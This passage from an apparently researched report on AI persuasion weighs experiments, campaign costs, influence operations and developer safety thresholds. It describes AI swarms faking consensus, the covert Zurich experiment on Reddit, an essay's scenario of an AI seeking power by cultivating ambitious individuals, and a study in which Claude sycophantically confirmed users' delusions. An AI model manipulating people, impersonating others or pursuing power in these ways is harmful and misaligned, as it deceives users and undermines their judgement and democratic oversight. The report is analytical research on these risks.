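Chen and colleagues used their response rates to calculate the cost of persuading one person. In the immigration experiment, the chatbot and the teacher's video had each raised support by about five percentage points after five weeks. If one conversation in twenty produces a lasting change, persuading one person costs twenty times as much as holding one conversation.

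| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid conversation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Conversation through a paid survey website | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The YouTube figure assumes that a real advertisement has only 1% of the effect that a video has in a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain in an advertisement that viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also used a price of $50 per thousand views, which practitioners had reported from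 the 2024 election, although Google's own figures were between $2.70 and $8.10.

They did not reduce the chatbot's effect in the same way, assuming it would work as well on someone recruited through Meta as on a paid participant. The comparison depends almost entirely on this difference. If persuasion through YouTube kept 14% of its effect, the median expert's estimate, it would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per person persuaded.

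Chen and colleagues describe the exercise as a way to set bounds and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they recruited on Meta seemed less willing to engage. The range has barely changed since. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that it is $48 to $75 in the version published in a political science journal. "Persuaded voter" is also a generous term, because the researchers measured agreement with a policy on college fees and did not observe any votes.

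The two methods persuade a similar share of the people who see the advertisements. Of every 10,000 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, about 88 held a conversation of at least two statements. If one in twenty of those changed their minds, that would be between four and five people. Of every 10,000 people who saw the YouTube advertisement, five would change their minds. The chatbot has a much larger effect on those who talk to it, but so few do that the advantage disappears. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000 people. They call this a possible upper limit, because a university ran the advertisements and people respond better to universities than to most other senders. A month of advertising on YouTube would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The survey website has only about 110,000 active American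 users, of whom 5,500 would be persuaded.

Newer models would make the comparison more favorable to chatbots. In the 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, a chatbot raised agreement with the immigration policy by about 50% more than a campaign video did. If the lasting effect were larger by the same proportion, the cost per persuaded person would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49.

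An unpaid conversation cost $3.68, of which $3.63 went to recruitment and five cents to running the model. Under the same assumptions, a company whose users arrive on their own would pay about $1 per person persuaded. The owner of a popular assistant is therefore much closer to the cheap mass persuasion described in premise 4 than a party or lobby group that has to find its own audience.

### What real campaigns achieve

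The best evidence on persuasion in elections comes from field experiments. A campaign chooses at random which voters to visit, call or write to, and researchers later compare them with the voters it left alone. The comparison measures the combined result of reach, effect and retention in a real election.

In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments and estimated that campaign contact in American general elections had, on average, about zero effect on whom people voted for. Contact sometimes persuaded people when it came long before the election and the researchers measured its effect immediately, but that effect had faded by election day.

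By the autumn of an election year, voters know the parties and have heard from both sides many times, so one more campaign visit adds little. An AI system would be trying to persuade these same voters. The 13-point shifts in the contests with experts were in views on policies, so we can't infer from them how many people would abandon their party.

Conversations in the field can have lasting effects on other topics. Broockman and Kalla reported in 2016 that door-to-door canvassing durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. Persuasion might therefore work better on a referendum about an unfamiliar question, or on opinions that only later influence votes, than on a choice between two well-known candidates.

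Advertising similarly has small effects that can still be worth paying for. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a large archive of experiments that American campaigns had run on their own advertisements. Some advertisements were slightly but meaningfully more persuasive than others, and it was difficult to predict which. Campaigns could find out by testing, but the benefit went mainly to those with enough money to show the winning advertisement to a large audience. Language models make it cheaper to write many versions to test, but they don't change the price of reaching an audience.

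### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of paid attention by experimenting on people without telling them. From late 2024 to early 2025, they ran accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Language models wrote more than 1,700 comments for these accounts. Some were written as if by a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their posting history.

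Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. In a draft that circulated in April 2025, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The researchers showed that people will read an AI's arguments without being paid to, and will sometimes say the arguments changed their minds.

The r/ChangeMyView study is weak evidence of the effect's size. The researchers did not randomly assign posters to human or AI replies, and many ordinary comments are written with little care. People who post on the forum have asked strangers to argue with them, which very few voters do. A delta records what someone felt at the time, and nobody measured how long the change lasted.

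The experiment was unethical regardless of its results. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. The false identities also made the comments deceptive, and therefore manipulative on nearly any philosophical account of manipulation. For example, a person who changes their mind about sexual violence because a survivor seems to have confided in them is relying on made-up testimony.

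The researchers argued that they could test persuasion realistically only if people did not know about the AI. The forum's moderators replied that OpenAI had studied the same question with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its members. But that method can't show who would pay attention in ordinary life. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

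### Influence operations and recent elections

Covert government campaigns also provide evidence about persuasion outside the laboratory, since they run without ethics review. The best-documented case predates modern language models. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. According to *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, 1% of users saw 70% of this content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

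The average user in the top 1% by exposure saw about 230 times as much of the agency's material as the average user in the other 99%. An operation can therefore produce many posts and views while hardly reaching most of the electorate. The agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, so a lack of changed votes does not prove that it failed.

AI has since become part of such operations. The same paper lists deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets that try to influence political debates. It also describes the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The sites are awkward to use, and their main audience seems to be programs that collect text for training language models. If a false story gets into the training data, a popular assistant might later repeat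 it to millions of people who have never heard of the network.

These examples show that people use AI to interfere in elections, but it is much harder to show that the interference changed a result. Government Technology magazine describes research from Britain's Alan Turing Institute on more than 100 national elections held since 2023. By May 2024, the researchers had found AI interference in 19 of them, but no clear sign that results differed significantly from what people expected based on polls.

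Comparing election results with polls would reveal a large last-minute shift, but probably not a shift of one point, because polls are often wrong by more than that. It would also miss the effect of a campaign that changed opinions before the pollsters called, since the polls would already include it.

Campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. American campaigns send billions of texts in each election cycle, and parties in India and Brazil rely heavily on messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Two-way AI conversations are closer than deepfakes to what the experiments tested, but they still require the voter to reply.

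### Swarms and faked consensus

A persuader who can't get people into a conversation might instead create conversations around them. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, defines a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories over time, work together toward a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to how people respond, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

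Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same text on a schedule. Platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent. In a campaign against a new dam, a swarm of fake accounts could include one posing as a farmer worried about water, another as a retired engineer who doubts the budget and a third as a student who likes kayaking. The accounts could post at different times, disagree about details and remember earlier conversations with their neighbours, while one operator decided what they all concluded.

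Such a swarm would exploit the reasoning that makes independent opinions valuable. Suppose you think strangers are right about local projects 55% of the time, and you have no opinion of your own. If ten of them independently oppose the dam and nobody supports it, you should be about 88% confident that they are right. If one person controls all ten accounts, you have heard only one opinion and should be at most 55% confident. If you didn't know about the shared control, you would still be 88% confident, because you would be reasoning correctly but counting one person as ten.

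Swarms might also do damage without persuading anyone. Thousands of accounts could harass a journalist or candidate out of public life before investigators worked out that the anger was artificial. Operators might even want people to discover a swarm, because once users know that many accounts are fake, they may distrust real people too, and anyone can dismiss an inconvenient critic as a bot.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* separates documented trends from projections. The documented trends include the Russian operation, the deepfakes and the Pravda network, none of which is a swarm in the full sense. The harms to democracy are projections. The paper's 22 authors call them "conditional claims that may materialize", especially where platforms earn money from engagement and do little to check where content comes from. They expect some people to move to smaller communities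 or rely more on verified news outlets, which might reduce the harm.

An earlier draft of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* claimed that human labour, blunt messages and slow revision had limited the Russian operation, and that language models "remove those caps". The published paper claims only that AI can help overcome such limits, and adds that technical shortcomings may not fully explain the operation's results. The change matters because cheaper labour would not help an operation that had failed mainly because people ignored it or already agreed with it.

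Fung and Lessig imagined that one side's machine would provoke the other side to build its own. The *Science* paper gives reason to doubt that honest swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and fear, and honest operators would give up the impersonation and deception that make malicious swarms effective. The paper recommends that platforms look for unusual coordination, whatever the accounts are saying, so that nobody has to decide which opinions are true. But members of genuine grassroots movements also tend to post about the same thing at once, and swarm operators would try to imitate them. The realistic aim is to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover.

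### Labels and dislike of AI outreach

Requiring AI systems to identify themselves does little on its own to reduce their influence on people who are already listening. In the immigration experiment, Chen and colleagues had one chatbot introduce itself as a person and another as an AI. Their effects on the five-point scale were identical immediately afterwards and differed by an insignificant 0.02 after five weeks. Other research has found that labelling written messages as AI-generated doesn't reduce their influence either.

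Disclosing the purpose works better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a notice about a chatbot's persuasive intent and practices roughly halved the chatbot's effect. The chatbot was mostly accurate, with 95.7% of its claims passing the researchers' threshold, so the notice must have worked mainly by making people more cautious about well-founded claims. That caution protects them from a one-sided advocate, but it also makes them learn less from accurate information.

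Judging from surveys, one would expect labels to matter more. Simon writes in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that people in many countries already view the use of AI by political parties, governments and news media negatively. Hedrih notes that people may see a chatbot in an academic study as more neutral than one run by a campaign.

Both findings could be true, because a label can affect whether someone starts a conversation as well as how they respond to it. The experiments paid people to stay, so they could detect only the second effect. If a notice that a text came from an AI halved the number of voters who replied, it would halve the campaign's total effect even if those who replied were just as easy to persuade. The candidate might also lose some goodwill among people who never replied. To measure these losses, a campaign would have to randomly assign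 voters to receive the same text with or without the notice, then survey both those who replied and those who didn't.

### Is the danger to elections overstated?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, reviewed the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They concluded that the large effects people had predicted from generative AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. In an excerpt, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, they say this is because mass persuasion is difficult, campaigns have trouble reaching the right people, and tailoring messages to individuals has only a small benefit.

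Simon compares the fear of AI with the earlier fear of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to target voters using their personal data. Later research largely discredited the idea that such targeting was as powerful as people had feared. He accepts that chatbots can persuade, but points out that participants in the experiments were paid, and expects people to discount or avoid chatbots they disagree with, as they do with politicians and newspapers. The philosopher Dan Williams similarly argues that people are harder to fool than the usual warnings imply, and that much misinformation reaches people who already want to believe it.

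For national elections, the evidence on retention and reach mostly favours the sceptics. Nobody has shown that an AI campaign changed the result of one. A single conversation with a chatbot has little remaining effect after ten months, few people accept an invitation to have one, and ordinary campaign contact barely affects general elections. However, the review of 2024 is better evidence about deepfakes and mass-produced text than about chatbots that can out-argue champion debaters, because the contests that showed this ability took place in 2025 and 2026.

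The two sides also disagree about why the Russian operation had no measurable effect. If it lacked enough skilled writers, AI has removed the obstacle, but AI has changed much less if people rarely saw the posts or already held firm views. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They write that limited attention and existing opinions have long held back mass persuasion and that AI "does not obviously remove either constraint". One of them, Christopher Summerfield, also co-wrote the *Science* paper, so it is possible to take swarms seriously and still doubt that AI can easily reach everyone.

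Part of the disagreement is about what counts as damage. *Don't Panic (Yet)* treats alarm about AI as a distraction from the more serious threats of voter disenfranchisement and attacks on the integrity of elections. Simon is more worried that careless use of AI by governments, parties and news organisations will weaken trust in them. The *Science* paper also predicts a loss of trust, but expects it to come largely from fake participants. Comparing election results with polls would reveal neither harm. A swarm could also weaken the public's judgement by making people overestimate support for a policy, even if it didn't change who won.

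Better evidence on votes would require campaigns to choose at random whom their AI systems contact, which they could do in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Public records will show whether those people voted but not for whom, so researchers would also have to survey them after the election, including the large majority who never replied to the AI.

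## Could later systems come closer to mind control?

Trials in the 2026 midterms would measure only the systems that campaigns use now. Developers keep building more capable ones, and some people expect that a later model could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Others think human psychology will keep models from becoming much more persuasive than they already are. Size alone probably won't make them much more persuasive. If each tenfold increase in computing power keeps adding about 1.6 points, raising an average effect from 14 points to 50 would take more than twenty such increases. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether something else could make models far more persuasive.

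### Vigilance, evolution and reading time

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in a 2020 book that people are hard to fool. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises Mercier's evidence that most propaganda, advertising and missionary work has achieved little. People are sceptical of new claims, especially ones that conflict with what they already believe or come from unfamiliar sources.

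Mercier draws on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which he helped Dan Sperber and others develop. It holds that people check a message while still working out what it means. They consider whether the speaker is competent, well-meaning and has been right before, and whether the claim fits what they already know. Some of these checks seem innate, and others are learned, such as discounting advertisements.

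As Barnes noted, the historical record mostly covers brief contact, so it is weaker evidence about a source that someone already trusts. Maynard also points out that people stay vigilant by looking for reasons to doubt, so they provisionally accept a message that gives them none.

Evolution is another reason to expect a ceiling on persuasion. Barnes thought it had left few easy ways to manipulate people. Similarly, a reader commenting on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, because human reproduction has long depended on influencing other people but hardly at all on advanced mathematics. This is plausible but not conclusive. Evolution also shaped human running, yet a bicycle is faster than any runner. Persuasion may still be harder to improve on than running, because people probably evolved to resist persuaders.

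Reading speed is a simpler limit. An adult who reads about 240 words a minute can read at most about 3,400 words in a 14-minute conversation, however quickly the AI writes. Language models seem to have beaten expert debaters mainly by making more claims, and that advantage stops growing once the other person is reading continuously. The models' lead vanished when they had to write at human speed and length. That result is consistent with a ceiling on how much a persuader can achieve per word, though Clark, in *Import AI 462*, takes the contest as a sign that those who control AI can change society.

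Reading time limits how much an assistant can tell someone in one conversation, but it is a much weaker limit over a long relationship. Someone who read an assistant's replies for an hour a day would read more than five million words in a year.

### Why a persuasive message can be hard to find

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, examined a different obstacle, the work of choosing what to say. His persuader tells no lies and only decides which facts to mention. The listener starts with a probability for every way the world might be and updates correctly on each fact. The persuader wants the listener to believe a claim *E*, and needs to know whether some selection *R* from the available facts is enough:

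π(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*

Here π(*E* | *R*) is the probability the listener gives to *E* after hearing the facts in *R*, and *p* is the level of belief the persuader needs, such as 0.9.

Facts change one another's meaning. If the chief engineer of a dam resigned last month, the project may be in trouble. If she had also just turned 65, she may simply have retired. The persuader therefore can't score each fact separately and pick the best ones. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible selections, and each additional fact doubles the number.

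Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can quickly check whether a given selection works, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one that works in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. It would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which they have failed to find fast solutions for decades.

The usual way to prove that a problem is hard is to show that a fast method for solving it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. Wojtowicz uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether one can choose sets from a collection so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen set. His proof has a gap because it assumes that if no item belongs to every set in a group, then no two of those sets overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample, since no item is in all three but every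 pair overlaps. The persuasion problems he constructs are easy, because revealing every fact works whenever revealing only some of them does.

The theorem is still true, because a different hard problem can replace exact cover. Suppose a listener has many separate doubts. Each fact rules out several possibilities in which the claim is false, but it also slightly weakens the case by ruling out one in which the claim is true. One can choose the probabilities and the threshold so that the persuader succeeds only by answering every doubt with at most a fixed number of facts in total. Deciding whether this is possible is the set cover problem, which Richard Karp proved to be NP-complete in 1972.

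Wojtowicz uses the result to explain why law, advertising and politics employ so many skilled people. It may also explain why people accept someone else's story even when all the facts are public, since recognising a convincing selection of facts is much easier than finding one. The same difficulty could leave targets vulnerable, because they may be unable to work out for themselves which selection would support the other side.

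The theorem is weak protection against AI because it concerns the worst case, and persuasion can be easy in other cases. In an example Wojtowicz gives, each fact is a random measurement and the claim is that the average is high, so the persuader just reports the highest measurements. The propagandist who shared only the unfavourable studies of a treatment was solving a problem of this kind.

A listener's limited attention also makes the best message much easier to find, though a short message may have less effect. If the listener will hear only five of the 30 facts, there are just 142,506 possible selections, which a computer could check in moments.

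A rough method that works on 2% of people is enough to change a close election, so a mass persuader doesn't need the best message for every listener. The theorem applies equally to human and machine persuaders, so a machine that can search faster still has an advantage. The theorem also doesn't cover lying, which gives the persuader more messages to choose from.

In the model, an honest persuader will fail, however long it searches, if no selection of true facts would convince a listener who reasons correctly. Real persuaders face a further obstacle because, unlike the persuader in the model, they don't know exactly what the listener believes.

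### Training, time and voice

A developer could try to make a model more persuasive by training it directly on persuasive success. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model brought only small gains, but the $100 million project that Barnes imagined would collect more than 500 times as many conversations. Nobody has published results from training on that scale, so the small gains don't show how much a determined developer could achieve.

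Sceptics reply that it is hard to train a model to persuade. A program can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but finding out whether someone has really changed their mind may take months. Developers could train the model on immediate changes of opinion, but it might then learn to produce changes that soon fade.

Long relationships could matter more than skill in a single conversation. Suppose, as in the earlier example of monthly conversations, that people lose 60% of any shift in opinion each month. An assistant that moved its user's opinion by half a point a day, probably too little for the user to notice, would eventually hold it about 16.6 points from where it started, if the effects kept adding up. That is about as far as a monthly conversation would move it if each one shifted it by ten points.

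It is doubtful that the effects would keep adding up. The user also talks to friends and reads the news, and might tire of a subject that the assistant kept bringing up. The company would also risk being caught, since researchers could question the same assistant and discover its bias. But a trusted assistant has the repeated contact that campaigns lack, and the experiments on single conversations have not tested the effect of that contact.

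Commenters on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* note that AI can already produce images, video and sound, which might influence people in ways that text does not. But human persuaders would also benefit from speaking. Speech, at roughly 150 words a minute, is slower than silent reading, so an AI that talked could make fewer claims than one that wrote. A spoken contest between AI and humans would therefore test whether AI has an advantage other than the number of claims it can make.

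Some people who expect superhuman persuasion argue that AI would only need to combine what the best human persuaders already do. One speaker may persuade religious audiences well, and another may persuade engineers well. If ten persuaders could each convince a different 5% of the public, a system that imitated the right one for each listener would convince 50%. But if all ten convinced the same 5%, the system would still convince only 5%.

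The evidence so far suggests a lot of overlap. Fitting arguments to the individual added very little in the British experiments. AI already persuades better in text than the most persuasive person in the contests with experts, but not by the large margin this argument predicts. AI may also be unable to copy some human methods. A commenter on the essay gives the example of the murderous cult leader Charles Manson, who controlled his followers partly through drugs and power games. A chatbot can't physically isolate someone, although it might persuade a person to do so.

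### Maynard's hypothesis about fluent, helpful chatbots

People judge sources partly by qualities that take a human effort to develop or show. Someone who explains a technical subject fluently has usually studied it, and someone who patiently answers questions for an hour probably cares about helping. A language model is fluent whether or not it is right, and it can answer questions patiently for an hour with almost no effort from anyone.

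Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals" because the model really is fluent and helpful, but its fluency and helpfulness don't indicate the knowledge or goodwill that they would in a person. His hypothesis, published in January 2026, is that conversational AI may bypass epistemic vigilance in this way even when nobody intends to deceive.

Advertising slogans also take little effort to produce, but people know this and know that the advertiser wants to sell something. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to the person's own question, and comes from something with no obvious stake in the outcome. Maynard adds that people may ask a chatbot to check things for them, such as whether a source is trustworthy. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its users may make them even less wary.

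Maynard says nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. He expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned, know their decision is important, have expert knowledge, compare several sources or often see the AI make mistakes. He also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust themselves to notice problems and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. They might equally learn from experience when not to trust it.

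Existing experiments only partly fit the hypothesis. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them weakens its effect much more than telling them it is an AI, as expected if seeming disinterested helps it persuade. But an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters was no more persuasive than they were. If fluent, patient text made people less guarded, the AI should have kept some advantage. The contest is an imperfect test, though, because participants didn't know whether their partner was human.

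Even if Maynard is right, the effect might not last. People learned to distrust advertisements and could learn to treat fluent AI text with similar caution. The danger would be greatest while they were still learning, or if correct and incorrect answers looked so alike that people couldn't learn from experience.

### Persuading a few powerful people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could choose several ambitious people, help each of them gain influence, and give more help to those who succeeded, without needing to sway whole populations. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took control of a state, and the essay argues that AI could help someone else do the same. It suggests the heads of AI companies as early targets, because their products reach so many people and write so much of the world's software.

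The essay is about an AI pursuing its own aims, but a human persuader could use the same strategy. Suppose each of 50 officials has an independent 2% chance of giving in. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the persuader needed one particular official, the chance would be only 2%, and if they needed a majority of the 50, it would be almost zero. The strategy is therefore most dangerous where any one of many people could do what the persuader wants without anyone else's help.

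Someone who debated the essay's author objected that societies react. A computer keeps the same weakness until someone fixes it, but people notice strange events and push back, and rivals already compete for any available power. The objection also undermines the 64% figure, which treats the officials' chances as independent, because an official who becomes suspicious can warn the other 49.

The author replies that an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did for years, and that having several candidates reduces its dependence on luck. This shows that a takeover is possible, but not that anyone could bring one about reliably. Most people with such ambitions fail, as the author admits, and studying only the few who succeeded makes success look easier than it is. Successful dictators also had parties, armies and money, so their careers are poor evidence of what an AI could achieve through conversation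 alone.

Still, the averages in the persuasion experiments are a poor measure of this danger. A system that shifted most people's views by only a few points could be disastrous if it gained the complete trust of one person with the authority to launch weapons or release a dangerous model. The best protection would be to require several people to approve such decisions, ideally people who don't all consult the same assistant.

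### Delusions and disempowerment in real conversations

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also cites "AI psychosis", an informal name for delusions associated with heavy chatbot use, as proof that existing systems can take over people's minds. Østergaard and colleagues (2025) linked long conversations with AI to delusional beliefs and subsequent harm. Individual cases can show that something dangerous is happening, but not how common it is or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

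*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how common the warning signs are. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Another Claude model rated the conversations so people didn't have to read users' private messages.

The researchers call users disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a conversation rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. They found severe potential for a distorted view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with severe potential.

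In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users ended relationships or confronted people they suspected of plotting against them, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their values. For example, some quickly regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. The true rates may be higher, since people don't always return to report what happened.

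These conversations differ from mind control because Claude rarely invented the false belief and nobody had chosen the conclusion in advance. Most often, Claude agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and the user then built on its agreement. In some of the worst cases, it responded to claims of organised surveillance with words such as "CONFIRMED". A system that strengthens whatever belief a user brings to it can't necessarily install a different one.

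The potential for disempowerment was higher when users were more vulnerable, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. We can't infer how a settled voter would respond from how someone in a mental health crisis does. But a fraudster or extremist group could seek out people in crisis, so the results suggest that some people need much more protection than the average effects imply.

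The study also found a reason to worry about training models on users' approval. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. However, Sharma and colleagues found that selecting the replies a standard Anthropic scoring model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

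Among the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have caused the rise, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have been giving ratings. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether Claude's influence on a person grew over months.

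The ratings are only approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counted as close to a "severe" one. Anthropic, which has an interest in the conclusion, says that Claude's influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases when people ask it about personal matters. Anthropic has also acknowledged that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address, and in spring 2026 it let three outside institutions design studies of Claude's use.

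### How developers define a dangerous level

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can reliably cause substantial changes in what people think and do in specified high-stakes situations, through its interactions with them. The changes must be reasonably likely to cause severe harm beyond what one would expect without generative AI.

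The company may publicly release a model that reaches the threshold only if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It may consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. The framework recommends only moderate security against model theft, on the grounds that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. It therefore relies partly on the social reaction that *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* doubts.

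Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a substantial change. It is unclear whether a model that shifted an entire electorate by two points would qualify, since the effect on most people would be small even if the harm was severe. The threshold also concerns deliberate misuse, so it may not cover a chatbot that reinforced delusions by accident. Google DeepMind (2026) says it measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well they work. Measuring both is sensible, because a model could be dangerous if it manipulated people often, or if it did so rarely but very effectively.

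The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, defined the highest level of persuasion risk as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, which is close to mind control. The level below was a model as persuasive as someone capable of changing a whole country.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

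The company reasoned that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts this for milder persuasion but objects that no social response could cope with a model at the old highest level. He adds that such a framework is meant to watch for dangers long before they arrive. His objection seems right, because rules against political misuse are useful now but don't reveal whether a new model is far more persuasive than the last one.

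OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to the hacking abilities of a coming model called Astra. A system that developers test thoroughly for hacking but hardly at all for persuasion could become dangerously persuasive without anyone knowing. Outside researchers usually can't get access to test it until after its release.

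### Evidence that would favour each side

The most useful experiment would repeat the contest with expert debaters for each new generation of models, with the AI writing at human speed and length. If later models still only drew with the debaters, that would be good evidence of a ceiling on persuasive skill. If they began to win by several points, they would be using some method more effective than producing more text. A spoken version would serve the same purpose and be closer to how people ordinarily persuade one another.

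Researchers could also test whether influence builds up over time. They could randomly assign willing adults to use one of two assistants for six months, one neutral and one with a slight lean on a minor policy question. Participants would consent beforehand to the possibility that their assistant was biased, and the researchers would tell them at the end whether it was. If the difference in opinion between the groups levelled off after a few weeks, long relationships with assistants would be less worrying. If it was still growing after six months, the results from single conversations would have seriously understated the danger.

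Maynard suggests adding hesitation and expressions of doubt to AI text. If people then believed the text less, whether or not it was accurate, its fluency would be part of the reason they had believed it. To test his idea about sophisticated users, researchers could check whether people who are confident they can spot AI errors spot more of them than other people do.

The evidence about delusions would be more alarming if studies that followed people over time found that heavy chatbot users with no earlier signs of illness developed delusions more often than similar people who rarely used chatbots. It would be less alarming if almost all the cases occurred in people who were already becoming ill.

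It is harder to imagine a safe test of whether AI could win over a powerful person. But organisations could run exercises, similar to their email fraud drills, in which an AI tries to talk consenting staff into breaking a rule that is harmless to break. The essay's argument would gain support if the AI succeeded much more often than a skilled human, even if only with a small share of staff. If staff who became suspicious usually warned the rest in time, that would support the objection that societies react.
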